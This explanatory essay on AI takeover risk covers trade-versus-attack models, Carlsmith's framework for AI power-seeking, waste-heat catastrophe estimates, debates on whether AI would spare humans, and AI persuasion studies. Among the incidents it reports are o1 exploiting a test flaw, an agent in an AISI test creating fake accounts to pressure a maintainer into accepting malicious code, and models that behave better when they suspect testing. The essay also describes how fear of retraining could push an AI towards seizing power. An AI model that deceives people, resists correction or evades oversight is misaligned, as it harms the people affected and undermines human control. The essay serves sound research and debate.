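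Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or needlessly altered would be too fragile a remedy. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, the right would have to transfer at least 1,000 to the AI system to make obedience worthwhile. Humans would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI system would also have good reason to doubt the promise, because humans would lose something every year they kept it.

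They therefore recommend rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. Humans and AI systems couldn't usefully sign a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it against the winner. But they could sign small contracts, such as one exchanging an hour of computing time for help designing a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side will have gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Unlike a right against deletion, a contract benefits both parties, so both have a reason to maintain the system of contracts.

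Whether trade is better than attack depends heavily on how long both sides expect to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein don't discount later gains, saying that doing so would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after each exchange that trade will end, the expected total from trade is only 3,000, however many exchanges the two sides plan. Attacking a peaceful partner would then yield more. For trade to yield more, the chance of its ending has to be below about 6 in 10,000 per exchange. The numbers are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say, and real gains from trade with capable AI systems might be enormous. But if one side is becoming much stronger, it is doubtful how long trade will last.

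Trade can also speed up that change. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon suggests that Finland refused partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. The refusal led to a war that both countries wanted to avoid. Computing power may be a similar concession, since it is what an AI system would most like to buy, and the more it buys, the better its chances in a later fight.

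Salib and Goldstein partly allow for this. They would not give AI systems a right to improve or copy themselves freely, because a sudden gain in ability could upset the balance of power. Nor would they give AI systems broad privacy rights, which could hide such a gain. These restrictions probably do as much for peace as the contracts do, and somebody would have to enforce them.

### Would an AI system still need to trade?

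Trade also requires humans to have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein argue that they might even if AI systems were better at every task. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour can do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer comes out $200 ahead by hiring the accountant and spending the half-hour on legal work. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI system that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers rather than use its scarce chips to control repair robots.

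Whether an AI system gains by hiring people depends on what it is short of. A system short of AI chips can gain by hiring people, because people don't need chips to live. But people need energy, and a system short of energy would get more from each unit by doing the work itself. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

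Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than force, which could get the AI system the same repairs without paying wages. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on the losses and risks of fighting to rule out force. They accept that this may fail once a system is too strong to need or fear people, and a system that strong is beyond Bales's Goldilocks zone. A reader's comment published online with Goldstein's introduction to the war paper compares people in that position to ants, suggesting that ants would have more pressing problems than how to bargain with people.

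AI systems might be able to make their promises verifiable in ways that countries can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists tools that might help, including interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a model. If people could check that a system was built to keep its agreements even when it would gain by breaking them, it could offer the deal in the second row of the first table, and humans could accept. But humans would need to be sure that the system couldn't later change itself or build a successor without the same constraint. Human promises would be harder to check, because nobody can inspect a future government.

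### Why people mostly obey the law

Many people want money and influence, and most of them get them by selling things, working for wages or winning elections. Some critics of the argument from power-seeking take this as evidence that AI systems would do the same. Trade usually leaves both sides better off, while violence is risky and wasteful. People can trade without sharing goals, and the law exists largely because their goals differ. If having power and different values were enough to make an agent try to take over the world, the critics say, history would contain far more attempts than it does. They also point out that greater ability makes it easier for an AI system to avoid people as well as to defeat them.

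People and companies mostly compete within the law, which is good evidence that wanting power rarely leads to violence under ordinary conditions. But they do so partly because breaking the law would probably leave them worse off, and that depends on no individual being able to overpower everyone else. A burglar who is stronger than any one police officer still has to deal with the rest of the force, the courts and the army. A person who could defeat all of them together would not have this reason to obey.

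Salib and Goldstein use companies as the example for their proposal, since companies are powerful, pursue their own goals, and already have the rights in question. Companies are usually weaker than the states that enforce their contracts, but the English East India Company was an exception. It went to India to trade, acquired an army, and by the early nineteenth century ruled much of the country. Trade was still profitable, but the company could get more by collecting taxes.

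Salib and Goldstein reply that law matters even when nobody can enforce it perfectly, because it gives millions of people a shared expectation of what others will do. Police, judges and soldiers are more likely to act together against whoever breaks a familiar rule. This should help against an AI system that depends on some people's cooperation or would lose to a united opposition. It would help much less against one that could defeat everybody acting together.

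More than fear restrains people, as Thorstad's example of the bank robbery showed. The critics may be right that an AI system trained on human writing would have some of the same reluctance. But then people would be protected by the system's values, not by the usual advantages of trade.

### When taking over is hard

*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), a later essay by Carlsmith, centers on how much an AI system would gain by breaking the rules compared with following them. He writes that his earlier work, including the 2021 report, left instrumental convergence too vague. Like Thorstad, he holds that the usefulness of power isn't enough to predict what a system will do, which also depends on its other options and on what might go wrong.

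Carlsmith first requires that the system plan and understand the uses of power, as in the 2021 report, and that it care about results far enough ahead for power to help. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to break into other computers, even if using them would speed up the work. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because companies want AI that can run projects. But he thinks many useful tasks don't need very long time horizons.

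If a system meets these conditions, its choice depends on its chance of success and on how it values several things. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms ("ambition"), minds lying and stealing ("inhibition") and dreads prison ("failure aversion"), and on how happy she is in her present job ("satisfaction").

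Carlsmith gives no numbers for an AI system, but a simple version of the comparison is that it seizes power if

p × (pay-out − inhibition) + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of the best permitted option

where p is its chance of success. Suppose the pay-out is worth 100. The last column below gives the chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile.

| AI system | Inhibition | Value of failure | Value of best permitted option | Chance needed |
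|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly content | 10 | 0 | 60 | 67% |
| Expects retraining soon | 10 | 0 | 20 | 22% |
| Fairly content and afraid of failure | 10 | −100 | 60 | 84% |
| Fairly content, with strong scruples | 35 | 0 | 60 | 92% |

All four systems would gain from having power, but a system with a 50 per cent chance of success would try to seize it only if it expected retraining soon. Relative power does most damage by reducing the value of a system's peaceful options. If people are likely to attack a rising system, it has less to lose and will accept worse odds of success. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would make peaceful options more valuable, giving the system more to lose.

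The trade-offs nearly disappear if taking over is very easy. With success almost certain, the system can ignore what would happen if it failed. If it can also choose among many ways of taking over, it can probably find one that doesn't conflict with its scruples. For example, a system that won't kill might be able to take control of the world's computers without harming anyone directly. It only has to value power slightly more than its best permitted option, so even a weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to motivate a takeover. An outcome it values at 61 would beat a permitted option it values at 60.

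Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic literature on AI risk relies on this case, often without examining what happens otherwise. Writers usually assume that a single superintelligent system has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Carlsmith finds this worryingly plausible if AI improves extremely fast, but not inevitable. The first such system would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker ones, which people could have used to improve computer security and watch for signs of trouble.

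When an AI takeover is neither easy nor impossible, people can reduce a system's chance of success, which Carlsmith calls option control, or change what it wants, which he calls motivation control. Societies use both against crime. Shops lock their doors and parents teach children that stealing is wrong, and neither would work nearly as well alone. Similarly, an AI system's motives might not have to be perfect if it had little chance of seizing power, nor the security around it if it had little wish to break out.

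This offers limited reassurance, because Carlsmith expects the default path to lead to what he calls a global vulnerability condition. Humanity would then keep its power only if people limited what AI systems could do, or if the systems chose not to use their dangerous options. Limiting superintelligent systems would probably take a great deal of work by other advanced AI, and people would rely on that AI not to join the systems it was guarding.

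## Could control of nature alone cause a catastrophe?

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without wanting anything from people. Suppose a misaligned system already has mines, power stations and robot factories, however it got them, and can build more without human help. It has no wish to command anyone and wants as much computing power as it can get. People could still lose the land, energy and materials they need to live, or be harmed by the side effects of the system's industry.

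Bales gives two reasons why an AI system's gain in power-to could by itself disempower people. First, an agent may gain this power by taking what others need. A better way of mining can leave everyone with more metal, but stealing metal may be easier, and the supply of easily reached ore is limited. Second, using power changes the world other people live in. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who wrote that whoever plants trees or poisons forests "decides possibilities and burdens for generations to follow".

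### Land and atoms

Families who live above a new dam lose their farms when the water rises, whether or not the dam's owner cares where they go. An AI system that needed electricity could cover far larger areas with solar panels and displace the people living there. It might do this legally, since it could pay more for land and power than people could afford.

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system with the wrong goals neither hates people nor loves them, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He imagined a system with machines that could build things atom by atom. Such a system would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange the matter it wanted.

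Taken literally, the line refers to the matter in people's bodies, which is the least valuable thing they have. Everyone alive weighs roughly 400 million tonnes in total, while the world mines several billion tonnes of coal every year. Farmland, fresh water and a cool atmosphere would matter much more to a large industrial project, and losing them would also kill people.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a different comparison, which he calls the gorilla problem, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond" what humans allow them, as quoted in the NZ Herald. Hunters have killed many gorillas, but much of the damage came from people who wanted timber, minerals or farmland and had no plans for gorillas. Unlike gorillas, people can sue, sabotage machines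 and make weapons, so the comparison holds only for an AI system that could not be stopped by these means.

According to Bales, an AI system with great power over nature may have reason to do things that incapacitate people "even if humans pose no threat and offer no opportunities". It could therefore cause a catastrophe without being in the Goldilocks zone, where an AI system can control people and still gains by doing so.

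### How much heat would it take?

Among the side effects of industry, waste heat is the easiest to calculate. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a planet that has to get rid of more heat settles at a higher temperature. If A is the sunlight Earth absorbs, W the extra heat from industry and T₀ today's average surface temperature, the new temperature is

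T = T₀ × ((A + W)/A)^¼

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (TW). Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 122,000 TW. If industry released a tenth of that, 12,200 TW, as heat, the surface would warm by roughly 7 K, from 288 K (15 °C) to about 295 K. The energy balance in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) gives the same answer.

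Reaching 12,200 TW means multiplying today's energy use by about 610. At one doubling a year, this takes a little over nine years.

| Years of doubling | Energy use (TW) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 K |
| 5 | 640 | 0.5% | 0.4 K |
| 7 | 2,560 | 2% | 1.5 K |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8% | 5.9 K |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 11 K |
| 13 | 163,840 | 134% | 68 K |

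Most of the warming would come at the end. After five years the heat would have raised temperatures by less than half a degree, so people might reasonably worry about other things. In the fourteenth year the average surface temperature would pass the boiling point of water.

These figures rest on the assumptions that the fourth-power law applies directly to the surface and that nothing else about the climate changes. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice leaves a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight. Spread over the whole planet, 12,200 TW is about 24 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect that to cause roughly 3 K of warming once these feedbacks have acted. Scaling up in proportion gives about 18 K for 24 watts, though this can't be relied on so far beyond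 a doubling. The oceans would delay the warming by some years, but it would probably exceed 7 K in the end.

Another assumption is that the energy comes from something like nuclear fusion. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but a system that relied on them would take over farmland. If panels covered all the land on Earth and turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would supply a little over 5,000 TW, which is only about eight doublings from today's energy use.

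The speed is the most speculative part. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including building more machines. He found that it could double its physical output about once a year with 2017 methods. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, though to well under two years. Today's economy has few such machines, so Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again. Energy use could also grow more slowly than output. If it doubled every two years, the system would need more than eighteen years to reach the 7 K mark.

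Slower growth would take much longer to reach the boiling point. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that it would take 67 years at 15 per cent a year. The physicist Tom Murphy, whose calculation UC San Diego describes, found that it would take just over 400 years at past rates of growth. Murphy said his calculation only showed that such growth can't continue and was not a prediction.

An AI system might well stop the heating for its own reasons. In the model in *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* (2025), growth can continue only if the heating is limited, and a system that wanted to keep growing could move its factories into space or reflect sunlight away. But computer chips work at temperatures that would kill a person within hours, so the heat would harm people well before it harmed the machines.

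### Would it cost much to spare people?

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A very advanced AI system might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of orbiting solar collectors, and it could leave Earth its usual sunlight by giving up less than a billionth of the energy it gained. Some people conclude that such a system would leave us alone.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny fraction of its resources. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and nobody expects Arnault to give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He might spend it on something he wanted, so what he wants matters far more than how rich he is. Yudkowsky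 and Nate Soares make the same point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the example that hardly anyone keeps a pile of exactly forty-one stones at home, although it would be very easy.

They add that leaving the gap would take some work. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so a hole in the swarm would not naturally stay in line with the planet. Heat radiated by the collectors could also cook Earth unless the system aimed it elsewhere.

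Yudkowsky doubts that people could get sunlight from an AI system by trading for it. He compares this to getting $77 from Arnault for a biscuit, when Arnault can buy one elsewhere for much less. The principle of comparative advantage assumes that both sides go on existing. It didn't protect most working horses after the car arrived, because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay. It would protect people only if what they made with the sunlight were worth more to the AI system than what it could make with the same sunlight, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd.

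Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that an AI system that cared nothing for people, and had no outside reason to keep them alive, would probably kill them as it expanded. They disagree about how likely a system is to care so little. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that getting an AI system to care even slightly would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that he found this unconvincing because so little was at stake. He guessed that an AI system would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend much more than that on preserving wildlife, or on honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks training is likely to produce messy goals, so a system could quite plausibly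 have some weak preference about the civilisation that made it.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about AI risk, added in the same discussion that the system could have practical reasons to spare people. They might be of some use for science or trade, and the system might be unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. Soares had also argued that removing people would be safer than watching them in case they built a rival AI. Shulman thought that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with that person's food and energy.

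Soares accepted that an AI system might well care a little about something resembling people, but he doubted that this would save actual people. People who decide to protect nature often remake it to suit their own taste, and a system that liked some features of humans might similarly build an improved imitation of them.

A reader of Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) raised a better objection, that an AI system with slight concern for people need not spend a small share of its resources on them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the money on apples. Similarly, if sparing Earth delayed an AI system enough that it lost one galaxy in a billion, the loss would be a tiny fraction of its resources but still a whole galaxy. A system that wanted galaxies more than people would take that galaxy,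 however many others it already had.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, and that people show such concern all the time. Hardly anyone would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. But he granted that a system that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to make an exception for people. The small share of resources needed to spare Earth therefore helps people if an AI system's goals include something like a rule against killing, or if it wants each further galaxy less than the last. It helps very little if the system values only the total amount it produces.

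The fraction of sunlight also understates how much sparing people would slow a system's growth early on. A system that has not yet reached space has only Earth to use, and the oceans would be convenient for cooling its computers. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would delay its growth by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. A month's delay would matter little to a patient system with no rivals, but it could matter a great deal in a race. If systems doubled in size every year, one that paused for a month would be about 6 per cent smaller than a rival that didn't, and one that paused for a year would be half the size. Christiano considers such conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

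An AI system willing to use a small share of its resources to keep people alive might still not preserve Earth as people know it. Greenblatt points out that keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled outside would take fewer resources, and that scanning their brains and running them as computer programs would take fewer still. He guesses that about half of the people alive would die after an AI takeover, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent, most of it from industrial expansion. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. His estimates are useful mainly as an example of how someone can reject near-certain extinction and still expect billions of deaths.

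### Leaving Earth to humans

Some people who expect AI systems to spare Earth also expect them to take everything else. Bales suggests two ways humans might keep Earth while AI systems took the rest of the Milky Way. The AI systems might care a little about people, or people might have weapons so destructive and well protected that taking Earth would not be worth the retaliation.

This would still be an AI takeover, but it is harder to say whether it would be a catastrophe. People could live well for millions of years around one star, in a galaxy of more than a hundred billion, and still have lost nearly all of what they might have built. Carlsmith's sixth premise describes this kind of loss.

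Bales thinks the answer depends partly on what the AI systems did with the rest. The loss would be smaller if their civilisation were morally good in its own right than if they filled the galaxy with machinery that benefited no one. The answer also depends on whether we are morally required to put as many resources as possible to good use, or whether one flourishing planet is enough. And even if people had good reason to avoid an outcome beforehand, it might be fair once the AI systems existed, if those systems mattered morally and greatly outnumbered humans.

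Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thought that people who warned of near-certain death ought to be right about the death, even if they cared more about the galaxies. Soares replied that he meant actual death, and that he thought humanity was unlikely to be left alive but confined to its own solar system. He also doubted that people would care so little about the distant future if they thought it over.

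A planet too hot for crops would be a catastrophe on anyone's view, but losing the galaxy while keeping Earth would be one only for someone who thinks humanity has a great deal to do beyond Earth. Keeping Earth could also be unstable. If only an AI's slight preference protects people, they are in much the same position as gorillas in a reserve and would have no way to object if that preference changed.

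### What this route still needs

A catastrophe through control of nature alone doesn't depend on several claims that the argument about controlling people relies on. The AI system could be very bad at persuasion and threats. People wouldn't have to be useful or dangerous to it, and taking their labour by force wouldn't have to work better than paying for it. Such a catastrophe would also satisfy Carlsmith's fourth premise, but only in the version that doesn't mention power over humans.

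A catastrophe caused by control of nature alone would still require the system to have enormous physical capacity and to keep it while people tried to take it away. People would not let harvests fail for several years without responding. They would cut cables, bomb factories and pass laws. Even a system that did not want power over people would then have to outwit them, unless it was already so much stronger that it could ignore them.

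A catastrophe of this kind also requires a system with very large goals that are hard to satisfy. Bales points out that systems with modest goals would probably have modest needs. A system content with ten times humanity's present energy use would warm the surface by only about 0.1 K. Bales notes that modest goals are less reassuring if there are many such systems, comparing them to locusts, which can strip a region although each one eats little. About sixty systems of this size would together release enough heat for the full 7 K of warming.

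Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect at least one system with no such limit. If a company built an AI that settled for one small solar panel in the woods, it would consider the AI a failure and build another. Training on harder and harder problems also seems to reward persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 found that the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test's software, started the program itself and had it print the answer. An unambitious system might also find it easiest to do its job by building an ambitious one.

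The example of o1 shows that a model can be very persistent at a task, which is different from wanting ever more of something. The model had one answer to find, and its task ended when it found it. A company can earn a great deal from systems that work hard on one job and then stop. Yudkowsky's argument from competition is harder to answer, because it requires only one developer to make a system that doesn't stop. Binder similarly argues that any country that refused to automate its industry would fall far behind one that allowed it.

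## How well can AI systems influence and deceive people today?

If an AI system took people's land or energy, some of them would try to stop it. It might overpower them, talk them out of resisting, mislead them, or get some of them to help. Researchers have tested AI persuasion quite thoroughly. In text conversations, the best AI systems now change people's political opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. Researchers have also measured whether AI systems can get people to take a single action, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a pound, but these actions require very little of people. Nobody has measured whether an AI system could gain control of an organisation and keep it.

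### Champion debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Participants didn't know whether the partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, much like Dahl's measure of power.

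The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI systems' lead over them (points) |
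|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, because averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders. They found no reliable evidence that anyone was more persuasive than the average AI system.

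During eight hours of coaching, the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them, looked up how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and saw what the AI system would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

When the researchers held the AI system to roughly a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI system wrote 294 words in under a second. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were,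 and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

These percentages come from only 13 group averages, so they can't prove that extra claims cause the extra persuasion. But together with the result from the slowed-down AI system, they suggest that the AI's advantage comes mainly from how much it can write rather than from deep insight into the reader. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people. Models that included more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring the message to the reader's attitudes and background made little difference.

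People may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on harmless questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI system wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were chatting with a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI system argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. This can't explain the debaters' defeat, because the participants in those debates didn't know what they were talking to.

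In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity over seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

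### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Other researchers found much weaker effects when the AI system had to hide that it was trying to persuade people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

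Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The 21 points can't be compared with the figures in the table, which are distances on a scale from 0 to 100.

The small covert effect fits the idea that persuasion depends on presenting many claims to someone who is paying attention. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may get few chances to argue, and if it argues at length, it stops being covert. Velez and colleagues argue that experiments that assign people to openly persuasive conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation outside an experiment.

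Most people don't seem to want these conversations. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7 per cent replied. Even if each of those voters moved by 13 points, about as much as participants moved after talking to an AI system in the experiments with the debaters, the average voter on the campaign's list would have moved by about 0.2 points.

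The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants, most of them about ten months later. The AI systems' effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems were still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader still had a detectable effect on what they gave.

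Tadepalli goes further, arguing that AI persuasion doesn't work in the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this and lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. In OpenAI's first report on covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of reach.

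The election result is weak evidence, because many other things decide elections and it involved advertisements rather than conversations, which experiments suggest work better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a chat of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale.

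The low reply rate is better evidence that the main limit is getting people's attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI systems can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is modest given that AI systems write almost for free, presumably because most of the money goes to reaching people.

### Acting against one's own interest

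*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams of people with simple automated tools, at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They criticize earlier tests because participants had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. In one, the AI system tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted.

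A broader prediction, that trained people would stay ahead of AI at persuasion in general, would now be wrong. But the debaters' defeat doesn't contradict what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's interest. The donation result comes closer to contradicting it, because participants gave up real money and the AI system easily beat trained fundraisers. But no one could lose more than £1, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a £20 donation as too weak a test.

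In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that evidence is already refuting the prediction. She cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. Again, the study didn't test whether people could be persuaded to act against their own interest. The blogger also points to suicides after long conversations with chatbots. The stakes in those cases were very high, but individual cases can't establish how much the chatbot contributed or whether a trained person would have had less influence.

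An experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) involved more money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study included 572 people, counting the human advisers. Participants who received advice preferred the AI system's, but neither kind changed how much they decided to give. This doesn't contradict the fundraising result, because an adviser who helps someone think through a decision may not push in either direction.

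How well an AI system changes opinions may also be a poor guide to how well it gets people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour, including signing petitions. But the effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, and the fact-heavy conversations that work best for changing opinions worked less well for getting people to act. In the fundraising experiment, the researchers therefore told the AI system to explain what a donation would achieve.

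### Lies

Deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false because the belief is useful to the deceiver. An AI system can do this by inventing facts, hiding its identity, or making a promise it doesn't plan to keep.

AI systems seem to misinform people about as easily as they inform them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the system to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after it argued for the conspiracy than after it argued against it.

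The lies were easy to counter. A later correction reversed their effect, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The instruction and the refusals depend on the model behaving as its makers want, which a misaligned system might not do. Correction doesn't depend on the model's behavior, but someone has to notice the lie.

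### Fake accounts in a security test

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, could solve cybersecurity exercises. To see what the agents were capable of, the testers had deliberately given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

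In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes are accepted. Dahl would describe this as a failed attempt to gain power over one person in one matter. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI found no real-world harm.

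The agent's task was purely technical, but it turned to deception because a person controlled something it was trying to use. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, this is how a system would come to seek power over people. But one incident under unusual conditions can't show how common this is.

*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that AISI was at first unsure whether the agent had known its actions were real. In October, AISI published a follow-up in which it replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So ignorance of the harm doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe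 form of dishonesty".

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement is hard to interpret because the models may have become more honest, or they may behave better when they suspect they are being watched.

### Games, bargaining and blackmail

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiate in private before each turn, and can break any promise they make. In 2022 Meta entered Cicero, an AI system that combined a language model with a planning program, in 40 games of an anonymous online league. Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later found games in which it agreed with one player to attack a second, then promised the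 second player support.

In a 2024 study, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. They found that Cicero won because it planned its moves better, and that it was still poor at deceiving and persuading. Language models have improved so much since 2022 that today's systems may not share this weakness. But the study shows that winning a game that involves talking isn't enough to establish that the winner is good at talking.

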